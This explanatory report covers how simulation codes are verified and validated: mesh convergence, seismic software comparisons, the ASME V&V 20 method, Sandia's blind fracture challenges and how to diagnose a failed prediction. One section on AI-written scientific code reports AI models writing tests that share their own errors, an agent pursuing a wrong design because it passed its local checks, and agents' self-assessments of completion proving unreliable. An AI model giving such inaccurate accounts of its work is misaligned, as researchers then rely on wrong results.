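The formula A hᵖ keeps only the largest term in the error, so it works only when the cells are small enough that the other terms don't matter. Mathematicians call those cell sizes the asymptotic range. According to Rider, practitioners rarely reach it in meaningful simulations, so they usually apply the theory where it is not formally valid.

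The computing required is a large part of the reason. Halving the cell width in three dimensions multiplies the number of cells by eight, and the code usually has to halve the time step as well. Each refinement therefore takes about 16 times as much computing, and the finest of three meshes takes about 256 times as much as the coarsest. If an analyst has barely enough computer time for one run of a whole reactor or weapon, a proper study means making the main calculation on a coarser mesh to leave time for runs on finer ones.

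Many analysts therefore stop at two meshes and call the result converged if it hardly changes. Rider shows how badly this can go wrong with a code that gives 500 on one mesh and 510 on a mesh twice as fine. The change is only 2 per cent, but if the true order of convergence is 0.25, the results are converging to 562.8 and the fine-mesh result is 9 per cent too low. The analyst cannot detect this with only two meshes. If the analyst assumes first-order convergence and uses the safety factor of 3, the error bar is 30, so its upper end is 540, still well below the converged value. The engineers who designed Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform that sank in 1991, also relied on a mesh that was too coarse.

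A third mesh at least lets the analyst see the problem. Suppose the wall calculation had given 0.9600, 0.9900 and 1.0100, from the coarsest mesh to the finest. The differences are 0.0300 and 0.0200. Their ratio, 2ᵖ, is 1.5, so the observed order p is 0.58, far from the formal order of 2. Extrapolating with the formal order gives 1.017, and extrapolating with the observed order gives 1.050. An analyst who put the formal order into Roache's formula with a safety factor of 1.25 would report an index of 0.8 per cent, whereas using the observed order and a factor of 3 gives 12 per cent.

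An honest report in this case includes all three results, the observed and formal orders, and a statement that the calculation is outside the asymptotic range. It also gives the wide error bar and the reason for it, because the theory does not justify reporting the smaller figure. If 12 per cent is too much for the decision, the team can refine the mesh only where the temperature changes steeply, solve a simpler version of the problem on finer meshes, or pay for an experiment.

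Some results cannot support an error bar of this kind. If the three values are 0.96, 0.99 and 1.02, the successive differences are equal, the observed order is zero and the results show no sign of approaching a limit. If they are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.98, the observed order cannot be calculated because the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number. The analyst can report the spread of the results but should say that it does not bound the error. Rider still counts a study with equal differences as solution verification, "despite the bad results", because the person relying on the calculation now knows that it has not converged.

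The problem may be the quantity of interest. Rider insists that it must be one that can reasonably be expected to converge, and peak stress often can't. In elasticity theory, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite, so every finer mesh gives a higher peak. The analyst has to either model the real corner's small radius or choose another quantity, such as the force carried by the whole section.

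Mesh refinement also has a physical limit. Most codes treat each material as uniform within its region of the mesh. Rider points out that once the cells are small enough, the real material's irregularities are too large to ignore, and the equations ought to change. A perfectly converged solution may then describe a material that doesn't exist, which is an error in the model that refinement can't reveal.

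Numerical error still belongs in the total uncertainty. Rider complains that analysts quite often run a simple mesh study, declare that "numerical errors are small" and then leave them out of the total. He would consider including any estimate a huge improvement.

### Nine seismic codes and one set of data

Most engineers buy their codes and depend on the vendor's tests. *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) examines what such tests establish. ANSYS and ABAQUS, two widely used structural codes, had roughly 270 formal verification cases, and Oberkampf and Trucano were impressed by the documentation. But nearly all the cases were designed to demonstrate "engineering accuracy", meaning an answer close enough to the right one, rather than to measure the numerical error precisely. According to one manual, an exact comparison could require an infinite number of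 elements and was "neither practical nor desirable".

Oberkampf and Trucano completely disagreed, and the heated wall example shows why. Three ordinary meshes were enough to expose the faulty code, even though it would have passed a test that allowed a 2 per cent error. They found no extensive, documented set of tests for commercial fluid-flow codes, and cited a study in which three such codes performed poorly on relatively simple problems.

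The most thorough evidence on how far tested commercial codes disagree comes from the oil industry. To find oil and gas under the sea, a ship sends sound into the seabed and records the echoes, and software turns the recordings into a picture of the rock layers. Competing companies had each written their own software in secret, often from the same published formulas. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how Hatton compared these programs between 1990 and 1994, in work he first published with Andy Roberts.

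Nine packages, all written in Fortran, processed the same recordings from one marine survey. Each package had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment used perhaps 150,000. The main sequence was 14 published algorithms, each working on the previous one's output. A 46-page document specified the sequence and every adjustable setting. The experimenters compared the packages' outputs after each step and checked that the companies had followed the document. Every company had a recognisable quality system and a written testing policy.

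| Point in the sequence | Disagreement between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data from tape | about 0.001% |
| Step 4 | about 8% |
| Steps 6 to 10 | about 30 to 100% |
| After a data-compression step | about 20% |
| Final output | about 100% |

The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start and to about one at the end. *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, a later account by Hatton, says that three were needed to position a well reliably. Geologists outside the study confirmed that the nine final pictures could lead to different conclusions about where the gas or oil lay. A well in the wrong place could waste 20 million dollars.

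The table leaves out one type of error. Results from different packages were often shifted by one or two samples, the same mistake as in the faulty wall code, and Hatton corrected these shifts before calculating the disagreement.

He attributed the rest to software faults as well, for two good reasons. In earlier work, a single seismic package had given results that agreed to four figures on different computers with different compilers, so rounding and hardware could not explain the much larger differences between packages. He and Roberts also reported obvious discrepancies to the developers several times. Each time, the developers found a fault that had been in the package for some time, and correcting it removed the discrepancy.

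This proves that the tested packages contained faults large enough to matter. The developers traced only some of the discrepancies, though, so the rest may have had other causes. A published algorithm can leave small choices open, such as what to do at the end of a recording, and even a 46-page specification may miss some of them. The disagreement was two to seven times worse for the experiment's 20 proprietary algorithms, which differed somewhat from company to company.

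The experiment also could not show which package was right, since nobody can inspect the rock layers directly. No single package caused the disagreement, and different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. Hatton recommends checking important results with an independently written program but acknowledges that independent programmers sometimes make the same mistakes. A manufactured solution avoids this problem because the tester knows the exact answer.

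The original 1994 abstract, reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), reports that disagreement grew by about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code. That rate comes from one chain of seismic algorithms and should not be applied to other software. In his later account, Hatton argues that the lesson still holds because the participants' language, software and test processes were still in use. This is plausible, but he did not repeat the experiment.

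In a parallel study, Hatton used an automatic checker to examine 3.3 million lines of Fortran without running the programs. The code came from 47 organisations in fields including aerospace and nuclear engineering. The checker found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines. The rate had no clear relation to the field, and seismic software was better than average. One nuclear engineering package was so bad that Hatton called it "no more than a very expensive random number generator". Many of the faults might never affect a result, so this study is weaker evidence about accuracy than the seismic comparison.

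In ordinary use the differences could be even larger, because analysts choose their own meshes and settings. Rider quotes a saying that the analyst's name is "the biggest determiner on the answer."

### Scientific code written by AI

Many scientists now ask a language model to write their code. *Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026) uses surveys and focus groups of scientific programmers to argue that this will strain existing ways of keeping scientific software rigorous and valid. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting what the model writes. The article does not measure how many more errors get through.

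The reasoning behind the forecast is sound. Thousands of people use a popular scientific library, and each benefits from mistakes that others have found, but a simulation that a model writes for one student has only one user. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) argues that each user must therefore check each new program, and can't judge it by how the output looks, because a "wrong trajectory renders as beautifully as a right one." *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) likewise finds that the time-consuming part of the work appears to be shifting from writing code to verifying it.

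Surveys suggest that few users check the code systematically. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a recent task done with AI. In 52.8 per cent of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked. Only 7.5 per cent compared the output with a known result, 2.8 per cent used a suite of tests and 2.0 per cent asked a colleague to check. Researchers who reported more thorough checks were not reliably more confident in their evaluation. Confidence correlated mainly with how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

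*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same survey of 868 scientists. Those who used AI tools rated how productive the tools made them, and the best predictor of their ratings was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. They may have been judging productivity by the amount of code produced, whether or not it was correct.

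These figures need some care because the respondents described their work in summer 2025, before the most capable coding agents were available, and most used a chat program at an American university. Only 12 of the 506 worked at national laboratories, and many of the tasks were plotting or tidying data, for which a convergence study would make no sense. The survey also has no data from before AI for comparison. Fewer than a third of the respondents regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, so AI may be adding code to a system that already had too few checks.

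In *FUSION* (2026), a general-purpose AI assistant prepared the input for an established nuclear-physics code but misunderstood how the code defined a radius, so every radius was 22 per cent too large. The code ran normally, printed a smooth curve and gave no warning. A mesh study would not have caught the error, because finer meshes would only have brought the calculation closer to the exact answer for the wrong nucleus.

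Asking the model to test its own work is of limited help because the tests can contain the same errors as the code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed attempts to write finite element code, the type used to calculate stresses in structures. In 71 cases (28.5 per cent), the program and the reference calculations meant to check it shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. In a task on how metal hardens as it deforms, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected test results.

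A manufactured solution could fail in the same way. If a model misreads the equation, derives f from the misread version and writes the code to match, the errors will still fall by a factor of four at each refinement, because the test shows only that the code solves the equation used to derive f. So a person, or at least a separate system working from the original specification, should derive f.

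Longer projects can go wrong in a similar way. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes how a physicist supervised Anthropic's Claude Code for 12 working days as it wrote software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions on a fundamentally wrong design. It did not recognise the problem because the design passed its local consistency checks, and the physicist had to order a redesign.

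AI can also do some of the checking, since deriving source terms and running the same problem on several meshes is tedious but well defined. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that generates manufactured solutions, derives the source terms and runs the convergence studies. The order of convergence it finds still needs interpreting. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) reports that most solvers written by language models converge at first order, which is correct for a first-order method but a sign of a mistake in a second-order one. These checks apply only to code that solves equations on a mesh, because machine-learned models have no comparable convergence theory.

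*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports the most optimistic result. Yang's system automatically checks that a problem has a well-defined solution, that the code converges and that the error stays within bounds. Over 134 test cases, it cut the share of undetected failures from 42 to 1.5 per cent. Yang works for a company and reports on his own system, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Even if confirmed, it would not cover a misread specification unless the test cases included one.

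*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, is an OpenAI-led report on eight projects, mostly in biology. It found that agents did best when people could check the result against an external reference, such as the output of an existing program. The agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that the work was finished. In seven of the eight projects, people put most of their effort into building the checks and investigating discrepancies. When no exact match was possible, they used tolerances or other criteria they had fixed before the evaluation.

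## Comparing predictions with experiments

Only comparing a code's predictions with experiments can show that the code solves the wrong equations. But most existing experiments are a poor test of a code because people ran them to learn something else.

### What a validation experiment needs

Oberkampf and colleagues sort traditional experiments into three groups: those that explore a poorly understood physical process, those that supply data for building a mathematical model, and those that test whether a component or a whole system works. A validation experiment, by contrast, measures how accurately a code predicts a process whose conditions are known in detail. The researchers call the code, or the analyst who runs it, the experiment's "customer".

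An experiment's purpose affects what the experimenters record. Suppose a laboratory heats a wall to find out whether a new insulation chars. The experimenters only need to look for charring, so they may not record the temperature of the air behind the wall. An analyst who later simulates the test needs that temperature as a boundary condition, along with the heater's power and the wall's thickness and conductivity. If the analyst has to guess the air temperature, they can bring the code's prediction closer to the measurement by changing the guess, so the comparison proves little.

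Analysts and experimenters therefore plan a validation experiment together. The analysts run the code first to find where the predicted temperature depends most on doubtful physics, and ask for a sensor there. Oberkampf and colleagues also recommend measuring quantities of increasing difficulty, from totals, such as all the heat that passes through the wall, to local values, such as the temperature at one point. A code can get the total right only because its local errors cancel. In fluid dynamics this cooperation was slow to develop, at least in the United States, where the two groups often saw each other as rivals.

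The two groups still have to obtain their results independently. The analysts record their prediction before they see the measurements, and the experimenters do not use the code to process their data. For example, researchers who send shock waves through a material can measure its pressure, density and velocity, but without a suitable instrument they have to calculate its temperature with a shock-wave code. If they compared the code's prediction with this calculated temperature, they would partly be comparing the code with itself.

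The experimenters must also estimate how wrong their measurements could be. Random errors differ from one reading to the next, so averaging four readings halves them. A bias, such as the error from a sensor that always reads two degrees high, stays the same however often they repeat the test, but repeating the test in another laboratory may expose it.

Recording the prediction before seeing the experimental result matters because even an honest analyst who knows the result can drift towards the settings that produce it. Oberkampf and colleagues value accurate prediction far more than agreement with a result that was already known.

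### The V&V 20 calculation

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has standardised a way to calculate what can be learned about the model from such a comparison. The method appears in the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20. In *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, traces the method to a US Navy research programme of 1996 to 2000. The programme examined whether research codes for fluid flow were reliable enough to help design the next generation of ships.

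The calculation starts with the comparison error

E = S − D

where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. Each contains errors, so

E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D

The first three terms are the model, input and numerical errors from the start of this report. The last is the measurement error, with a minus sign because E subtracts D. The engineers want to know δ_model, but they can observe only E.

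They cannot know the other three errors exactly, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. These estimates are standard uncertainties, meaning estimated standard deviations, and they combine as

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The formula adds squares because independent errors partly cancel. The model error then lies roughly in the interval E ± u_val.

A mesh study gives the numerical uncertainty u_num, often through the grid convergence index, and the experimenters supply u_D. For u_input, the analyst multiplies the uncertainty in each input by how much the result changes per unit of that input. If an extra watt of heating raises the predicted temperature by 0.5 degrees and the uncertainty in the power is 4 watts, the heater contributes 2 degrees. Contributions from several independent inputs also combine as the root of the sum of their squares. The analyst can instead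 run the code many times with inputs drawn at random and measure the spread of the results.

Suppose the code predicts a peak wall temperature of 105°C and the sensor reads 100°C. The numerical, input and measurement uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 degrees. Then E is 5 degrees, u_val is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 degrees, and the model error lies roughly between 2 and 8 degrees.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval of this width contains the model error about 68 per cent of the time. For 95 per cent, the analyst doubles u_val and gets −1 to 11 degrees. The model probably predicts temperatures that are too high, but this one comparison is not enough to be sure.

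The formula needs adjusting when errors are related. An experimenter might calculate the heat lost by water in a pipe from the difference between its inlet and outlet temperatures. If both sensors were calibrated against the same faulty reference, they may both read a degree high, and the error cancels in the subtraction. Adding the two uncertainties as if they were independent would overstate the uncertainty in the heat loss.

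### How a poor experiment helps a model pass

If the laboratory used a cheaper sensor with an uncertainty of 6 degrees and got the same reading, the validation uncertainty would rise to √(1 + 4 + 36), or about 6.4 degrees.

| | Better sensor | Cheaper sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison error E | 5 | 5 |
| Measurement uncertainty u_D | 2 | 6 |
| Validation uncertainty u_val | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Model error, E ± u_val | 2 to 8 | −1.4 to 11.4 |
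| Model error, E ± 2u_val | −1 to 11 | −7.8 to 17.8 |
| Is E smaller than u_val? | No | Yes |

An analyst who counts the model as validated whenever E is smaller than u_val would fail it with the better sensor and pass the same model with the cheaper one. A coarser mesh that raised u_num to 6 would also help the model pass, so under this rule careless work by either group makes a pass more likely.

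Coleman interprets the second result differently. When E is no larger than u_val, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, and the experiment is too imprecise to measure it. When E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably close to E.

The V&V 20 procedure estimates the model error for one quantity under the conditions of one experiment, regardless of the accuracy the user needs. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure is not a pass/fail exercise. The pass criterion has to come from the intended use.

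Such a criterion reverses the verdicts. Suppose the decision can tolerate a model error of up to 12 degrees in either direction. The 95 per cent interval from the better sensor, −1 to 11, lies within that limit, so the comparison supports using the model under these conditions. The interval from the cheaper sensor extends to almost 18 degrees, so that comparison does not. Under this criterion, a better experiment helps a good model pass, so the laboratory has a reason to pay for one.

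Oberkampf and colleagues draw only weak conclusions when the uncertainty in either the computation or the experiment is large. They hold that no validation conclusion is possible without an estimate of the mesh error.

### Overlaid curves and better metrics

Engineers often plot the computed and measured curves on one graph and report "good agreement". An even looser method is to show coloured pictures of the computed and measured results side by side. Oberkampf and colleagues call this the "viewgraph norm", after the transparencies speakers used to show at meetings. Neither method gives a number that somebody else could check against a requirement.

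Judging curves by eye is also unreliable. If the wall's temperature climbs by 50 degrees a second, a prediction that runs one second late is wrong by 50 degrees during the climb, yet the two lines seem to coincide on a graph covering an hour. Conversely, a prediction of vibrations with the right frequency and strength but a slight delay can look wrong at every moment, even though the delay doesn't matter to the designer. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend comparing such results by frequency.

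A validation metric is a rule for turning the comparison into a number. The difference E is the simplest, but it can miss a difference in spread. Suppose repeated calculations with uncertain inputs give temperatures of 95, 100 and 105 degrees, and repeated measurements give 99, 100 and 101. The averages agree, so E is zero, but the calculated temperatures vary five times as much as the measured ones. The area metric is the area between the two cumulative distributions. With three values in each set, it equals the average gap between the values when they are paired from lowest to highest, (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7 degrees.

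Oberkampf and colleagues want any validation metric to account for numerical error, uncertainty in the inputs, and both random and biased measurement errors. They also want it to depend on the number of repeated measurements, since an average of 20 readings is better evidence than a single reading.

A prediction's accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the 2012 report that contains the bowling-ball example, compares two ways of forecasting the next day's highest temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. The National Weather Service, which uses computer models, was within 6°F on 90 per cent of days. Repeating today's temperature was within 14°F equally often. The difference shows how much the models and extra weather data contribute. Forecasters can measure it easily because they can check a prediction every day, whereas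 a weapons laboratory may have only a handful of relevant experiments.

### Agreement with data used for tuning

Calibration can produce excellent agreement on any of these metrics. Suppose the analyst sees the sensor reading of 100°C and lowers the heater's power in the simulation by 10 watts. The prediction falls from 105 to 100, and E becomes zero. The V&V 20 formula would then give an estimated model error of 0 ± 3 degrees, but the equations are as wrong as before. The analyst has chosen an input error that cancels the other errors, which violates the formula's assumption that the inputs were estimated independently of the result. The only clue is that the 10-watt adjustment is two and a half times the stated uncertainty in the heater's power.

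Calibration is legitimate and often necessary. Engineers who study vibrating structures rarely know how stiff the bolted joints are, so they vibrate the real structure and adjust the joint stiffness in the model until the model vibrates the same way. Oberkampf and colleagues consider this very effective but object to the field calling it "model validation".

To validate the tuned model, the engineers need measurements they did not use to tune it. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, includes this requirement in its definition of a prediction. The new measurements should also differ from the old ones in ways that matter to the intended use. If the laboratory tunes the model with nine readings from one afternoon and tests it on the tenth, the same mistaken heater power will fit all ten. A test at another power, or with a thicker wall, is more likely to expose the error.

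Held-out data can also lose its independence through reuse. If the team compares six versions of the model against the same reserved test and keeps the best, it has used that test for tuning and needs a new one to measure the chosen version's accuracy.

### The Sandia Fracture Challenges

People making a blind prediction cannot tune their model to the experiment, because they do not know the result. Sandia National Laboratories has organised several blind prediction exercises on how metal tears. In an early one, Boyce, Foulk and colleagues compared predictions from four teams. In 2012 Sandia invited outside researchers and engineers to join the first Sandia Fracture Challenge.

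The task was to predict how a stainless steel plate about 3 millimetres thick would tear as a machine slowly pulled it apart. The plate had a blunt notch and three holes, placed so that a crack might take any of several routes. Sandia supplied drawings and the results of standard tests on the same steel, about as much information as an engineer in industry would have. The teams had four months to predict the crack's path and the force and notch opening at which it would first start, then start again after reaching a hole.

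Thirteen teams submitted predictions without seeing the experimental results or each other's work. Their methods ranged from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations at several scales. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that none of the predictions completely matched the experiments.

| Quantity | Teams that matched the experiments |
|---|---|
| Path of the crack (either of the two observed) | All 13 |
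| Force at the first crack | Nearly all |
| Notch opening at the first crack | A few |
| Force at the second crack | 7 |
| Notch opening at the second crack | 1 |

A prediction counts as a match here if it falls within the scatter of the experiments in which the crack took the path the team predicted. The high score for force at the first crack partly reflects how little the force changed near that point as the notch opened. A team could be badly wrong about when the crack started and still predict the right force. The crack took the same path in nine of the ten tests at Sandia's main laboratory for the exercise. Among those nine, the force at the first sudden drop varied by about 3.5 per cent, while the notch opening varied by about a third.

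The predictions varied far more than the experiments did. Some teams gave one number with no uncertainty, while others gave ranges wider than the experimental scatter. No team reported a mesh-convergence study, so nobody could separate numerical error from errors in the modeled physics. Some misses came from simple mistakes, such as misreading the question or copying a result wrongly. The two teams that did best used quite different models of how metal fails, so the exercise could not establish which model was right. With only 13 entries, luck also contributed to the best score.

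The teams had predicted the crack's path through the plate in the drawings, but most of the plates the laboratory tested had slightly different dimensions. Of the ten plates, only the tenth had two of its holes within the permitted range of distances from the notch, and its crack skipped one of the holes. In most of the others, the strip of metal between the notch and that hole was too narrow, which probably drew the crack towards the hole. No team had examined how small variations in the dimensions would affect the path. The organisers recommended that future challenges give the teams each specimen's actual measurements.

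Defining success beforehand was also harder than expected. The organisers had defined the start of a crack as the moment a 0.1-millimetre crack became visible on the surface. But the cracks began inside the metal, with an audible noise and a drop in force, and most reached the surface only later. The organisers therefore reported both moments. A few confidential trial tests would have shown that the drop in force was easier to measure.

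The second challenge, in 2014, attracted 14 teams and used a titanium alloy pulled at two speeds. The third used a 3D-printed stainless steel bar with holes and internal cavities. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that participants generally predicted the overall deformation and failure better than in the earlier rounds, which suggests that the models had matured and the teams had learned from past mistakes. But the metal and the shape also changed each time, so some of the improvement may come from an easier problem.

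### Predicting beyond the tested conditions

Even a successful blind prediction is evidence of the model's accuracy only under conditions like those in the test. A validation point is a combination of conditions under which engineers have compared the model with experiment, and together these points form the validation domain. A prediction between the points is an interpolation, and one outside them is an extrapolation. In ASME's example, a traffic model that planners will use for rush hour should be validated with rush-hour data, not with data from a quiet Sunday morning.

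With many inputs, extrapolation is hard to avoid. If experiments cover 90 per cent of the range of each of 20 independent inputs, they cover only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of the possible combinations.

The boundary is also hard to draw. In the National Academies' extension of the falling-ball problem, analysts calibrate a model with air resistance using drops of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from up to 60 metres, then want to predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. The height is outside the tested range. The softball's size and density are within it, but its surface is different, and smoothness affects air resistance. A cautious analyst would trust the model only for the three tested balls, while a bolder one would trust it for any ball of intermediate size and density. How to adjust the uncertainty for such differences remains an open research question.

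For this reason, the National Academies conclude that nobody can justify just calling a model "validated". A validation statement has to specify the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the conditions. For example, another engineer can use and check the claim that "this code predicts the wall's peak temperature to within 12 degrees for heater powers between 100 and 300 watts".

When analysts must predict beyond the tested conditions, they can widen the uncertainty in several ways. One is to recalculate the effect of uncertain inputs under the new conditions. Uncertainty about the wall's conductivity, unlike error in the experiment's temperature sensor, carries over to the new prediction, and analysts at Sandia National Laboratories call it a "traveling" uncertainty. Recalculating its effect accounts for uncertain inputs but not for physics that the equations leave out.

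Analysts can allow for missing physics by applying the errors found in tests to new predictions. Suppose tests show that the code that ignores air resistance predicts fall times that are too short by 0.15, 0.43 and 0.79 seconds for a basketball dropped from 20, 40 and 60 metres. One method assumes that a new prediction could be wrong by as much as the largest of these errors, in either direction. Another fits a straight line to the errors, extends it to the new height and corrects the prediction, with a 95 per cent interval that widens with distance from the data. The table shows the results, assuming a standard uncertainty of 0.1 seconds in each measured time.

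| Time to reach the ground | From 100 m | From 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| Code without air resistance | 4.5 s | 6.4 s |
| Code, plus or minus the largest error seen | 3.7 to 5.3 s | 5.6 to 7.2 s |
| Code corrected by the trend in its errors | 5.5 to 6.4 s | 8.3 to 10.6 s |
| Basketball, with air resistance | 6.2 s | 10.9 s |

Allowing for the largest error fails at both heights. Extending the trend works at 100 metres but fails at 200, because the errors do not grow in a straight line. The trend's interval has a 95 per cent chance of being right only if the errors grow that way, and the analyst cannot confirm that with three drops from a 60-metre tower. Fitting a curve might work better, but the analyst would have to know which curve to fit.

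Analysts can also run several plausible models and treat the spread of their answers as the uncertainty. This helps when the models differ in the physics that matters, but models that leave out the same process can agree closely and all be wrong. For example, Sandia gave the 13 fracture teams images of the steel's grain structure, and no team used them in its model. The remaining option is to ask experts for a larger safety margin. That makes a miss less likely, though nobody can calculate by how much.

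None of these methods can guarantee that its interval contains the truth, because measurements inside the validation domain are consistent with many behaviours outside it. For instance, the air resistance of a smooth ball falls sharply once the ball moves fast enough. Drops too short to reach that speed cannot reveal the change, however often experimenters repeat them. Each method replaces the missing data with an assumption, which the engineer should state next to the interval. Engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 had to use a model called Crater far outside the range of its data.

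More experiments are the best remedy where they are possible. Oberkampf and colleagues suggest running some just outside the region where engineers trust the model, to find out where it starts to fail and how badly. They consider knowing that a model is doubtful for one use almost as important to a project as knowing that it is acceptable for another.

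## What to do when a prediction fails

Suppose the laboratory repeats the heated-wall test at a higher heater power. The code predicts a peak temperature of 160°C, the sensor reads 180°C, and the plan allowed an error of 12°C. The prediction has failed, but the cause is unknown. The sensor may be faulty, the heater may produce more power than its label states, the mesh may be too coarse, the program may contain a mistake, or the equations may leave something out. Each cause needs a different repair. Adjusting a coefficient until the code gives 180°C is the quickest response, but it hides the cause.

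### Finding the cause

The team first preserves the code version, input files, mesh and dated result, so that anyone can reproduce the failed prediction later. It also records the miss next to the pass criterion, and keeps that record even if the cause turns out to be a broken sensor. Rider (2014) observes that researchers rarely publish failures, although the papers that do report them are often very good.

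Next, the team tests each possible cause. Every test needs a result that would rule that cause out, because people who look hard enough can find some flaw in almost any experiment or program.

| Suspect | Test | Result that clears it | Result for the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Repeat the run with a second type of sensor | The sensors agree | 180 and 179°C: cleared |
| Inputs | Work out how wrong the heater's power would have to be | Far more than its uncertainty | 40 watts, against an uncertainty of 4: cleared |
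| Mesh | Halve the cell size twice | Small changes that shrink at the expected rate | Changes of 0.4 and 0.1 degrees: cleared |
| Code | Run a manufactured solution with the same options | Observed order matches formal order | 1.99 against 2: cleared |
| Model form | Measure what the model assumes | The assumption holds | 19-degree jump at a joint: not cleared |

The code models the wall's two layers as touching perfectly, so it predicts the same temperature on both sides of the joint. Sensors there show a jump of 19 degrees. The wall warped as it heated, and a thin air gap opened between the layers. The earlier test at 100°C did not reveal the problem because the wall was too cool to warp.

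An explanation also has to be large enough to account for the error. If the laboratory had found that the heater was 2 watts stronger than its label, that would have been a real fault, but it would have explained only 1 of the 20 missing degrees. The team should correct such a fault and keep looking.

Numerical error can be harder to rule out than it seems. Rider gives the example of analysts who used a fluid-flow code called Fuego to calculate a pressure drop for a study of reactor fuel. On three meshes it gave 31.8, 24.6 and 24.4 kilopascals. The last two results almost agree, and Roache's index gives an error bar of only 0.08. But the three values imply 16th-order convergence, which Rider calls absurd. The cells of the finest mesh were only about 30 per cent smaller than those of the coarsest, too small a difference to show a trend. Rider's own procedure, which excludes impossible convergence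 rates, gives 16.1 kilopascals, plus or minus 13.5. A team that had ruled out the mesh as the cause would have gone on to blame the physics for what might be a numerical error.

### Choosing a response

If the cause is a programming mistake, the team fixes the code and adds a test that would have caught it. For the wall, the team needs to replace the assumption of perfect contact with a closure model of the gap, and should measure the new model's coefficient on a separate sample of the joint. If the team instead picks whatever value changes the prediction from 160 to 180, the coefficient will also compensate for any other error in the calculation.

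Sometimes two explanations remain after the checks. The wall might be hotter than predicted because of the gap, or because the insulation conducts heat differently at high temperatures. A new experiment can distinguish between them if they lead to different results. For instance, the laboratory could clamp the layers together and repeat the test. If the wall then reaches only about 160°C, the gap caused the extra heating.

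A repair may not be finished before the decision is due, and some organisations don't budget for one. The team can then narrow the permitted use to heater powers at which the predictions have stayed within 12 degrees, widen the uncertainty, or refuse to base the decision on the code.

Widening the uncertainty lets the work continue, but the new range may still be too narrow for a wall hotter than the one tested. Suppose the wall must stay below 220°C and the code predicts 190°C at the power the designers want. With the original uncertainty of 12 degrees, the upper end is 202°C. Raising the uncertainty to 20 degrees, the size of the miss, gives 210°C, and the design still passes. But a hotter wall warps more, so the gap may be wider and the error larger than 20 degrees. The team cannot tell from one miss how fast the error grows, so it should not use the code for this design until it has tested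 a hotter wall.

After any repair, the team reruns the whole test suite, because the gap formula may contain a mistake of its own or spoil the prediction for the cooler wall. Agreement with the 180°C reading alone would only show that the code had been calibrated to that reading, so the team then predicts a result that played no part in the repair, perhaps for a wall with thicker layers, and compares it with a new measurement.

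### Why a miss does not identify its cause

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. A failed prediction therefore shows only that something in the combination is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, and Oreskes and colleagues described the same difficulty in groundwater models.

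For a simulation, the combination is:

sound experiment + correct inputs + fine enough mesh + correct code + adequate model → agreement

If the results disagree, at least one item on the left is false. With five items, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of faults. Ruling out a fault in the experiment leaves 15, ruling out the inputs leaves 7, and ruling out the mesh and the code leaves only one. The tests used to rule out faults also rest on assumptions. For example, two different sensors could both be wrong by 20 degrees, but that is much less likely than one faulty sensor.

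This way of narrowing the search depends on testing the code separately from the model. Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science, doubts that researchers can do this for complex simulations. In his account of climate modelling, scientists write a model based on physical principles, convert it into a form a computer can solve, and compare the output with data. If the output doesn't match, they change either the model or the numerical method, guided by physical intuition or a convenient formula, and try again. After many rounds, the combination fits the data, but nobody can say whether the model or the method would be right by itself.

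Pronskikh (2019) argues in *Computer Modeling and Simulation* that scientists can often avoid this by building a simulation in levels. For example, they first write a model of a single cloud, verify the code, and validate it with measurements of clouds. They then place the cloud model unchanged inside a model of a weather front, verify the larger code, and validate it with separate measurements of fronts. If the front model disagrees with the data, they may change the front model but not the cloud model inside it.

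Pronskikh gives a similar example from his own field, particle physics. Suppose a simulation predicts the wrong amount of heating when a particle beam strikes a collimator, a block that trims the beam. An analyst could correct the answer by changing the density of the atomic nuclei in the underlying model, but the simulation would then go wrong for other particles, energies or materials. Pronskikh accepts that tuning the parts of a model separately may fit the available data less well than adjusting everything at once, but he expects the model to work better outside the range of those data. He supports this with examples rather than measurements.

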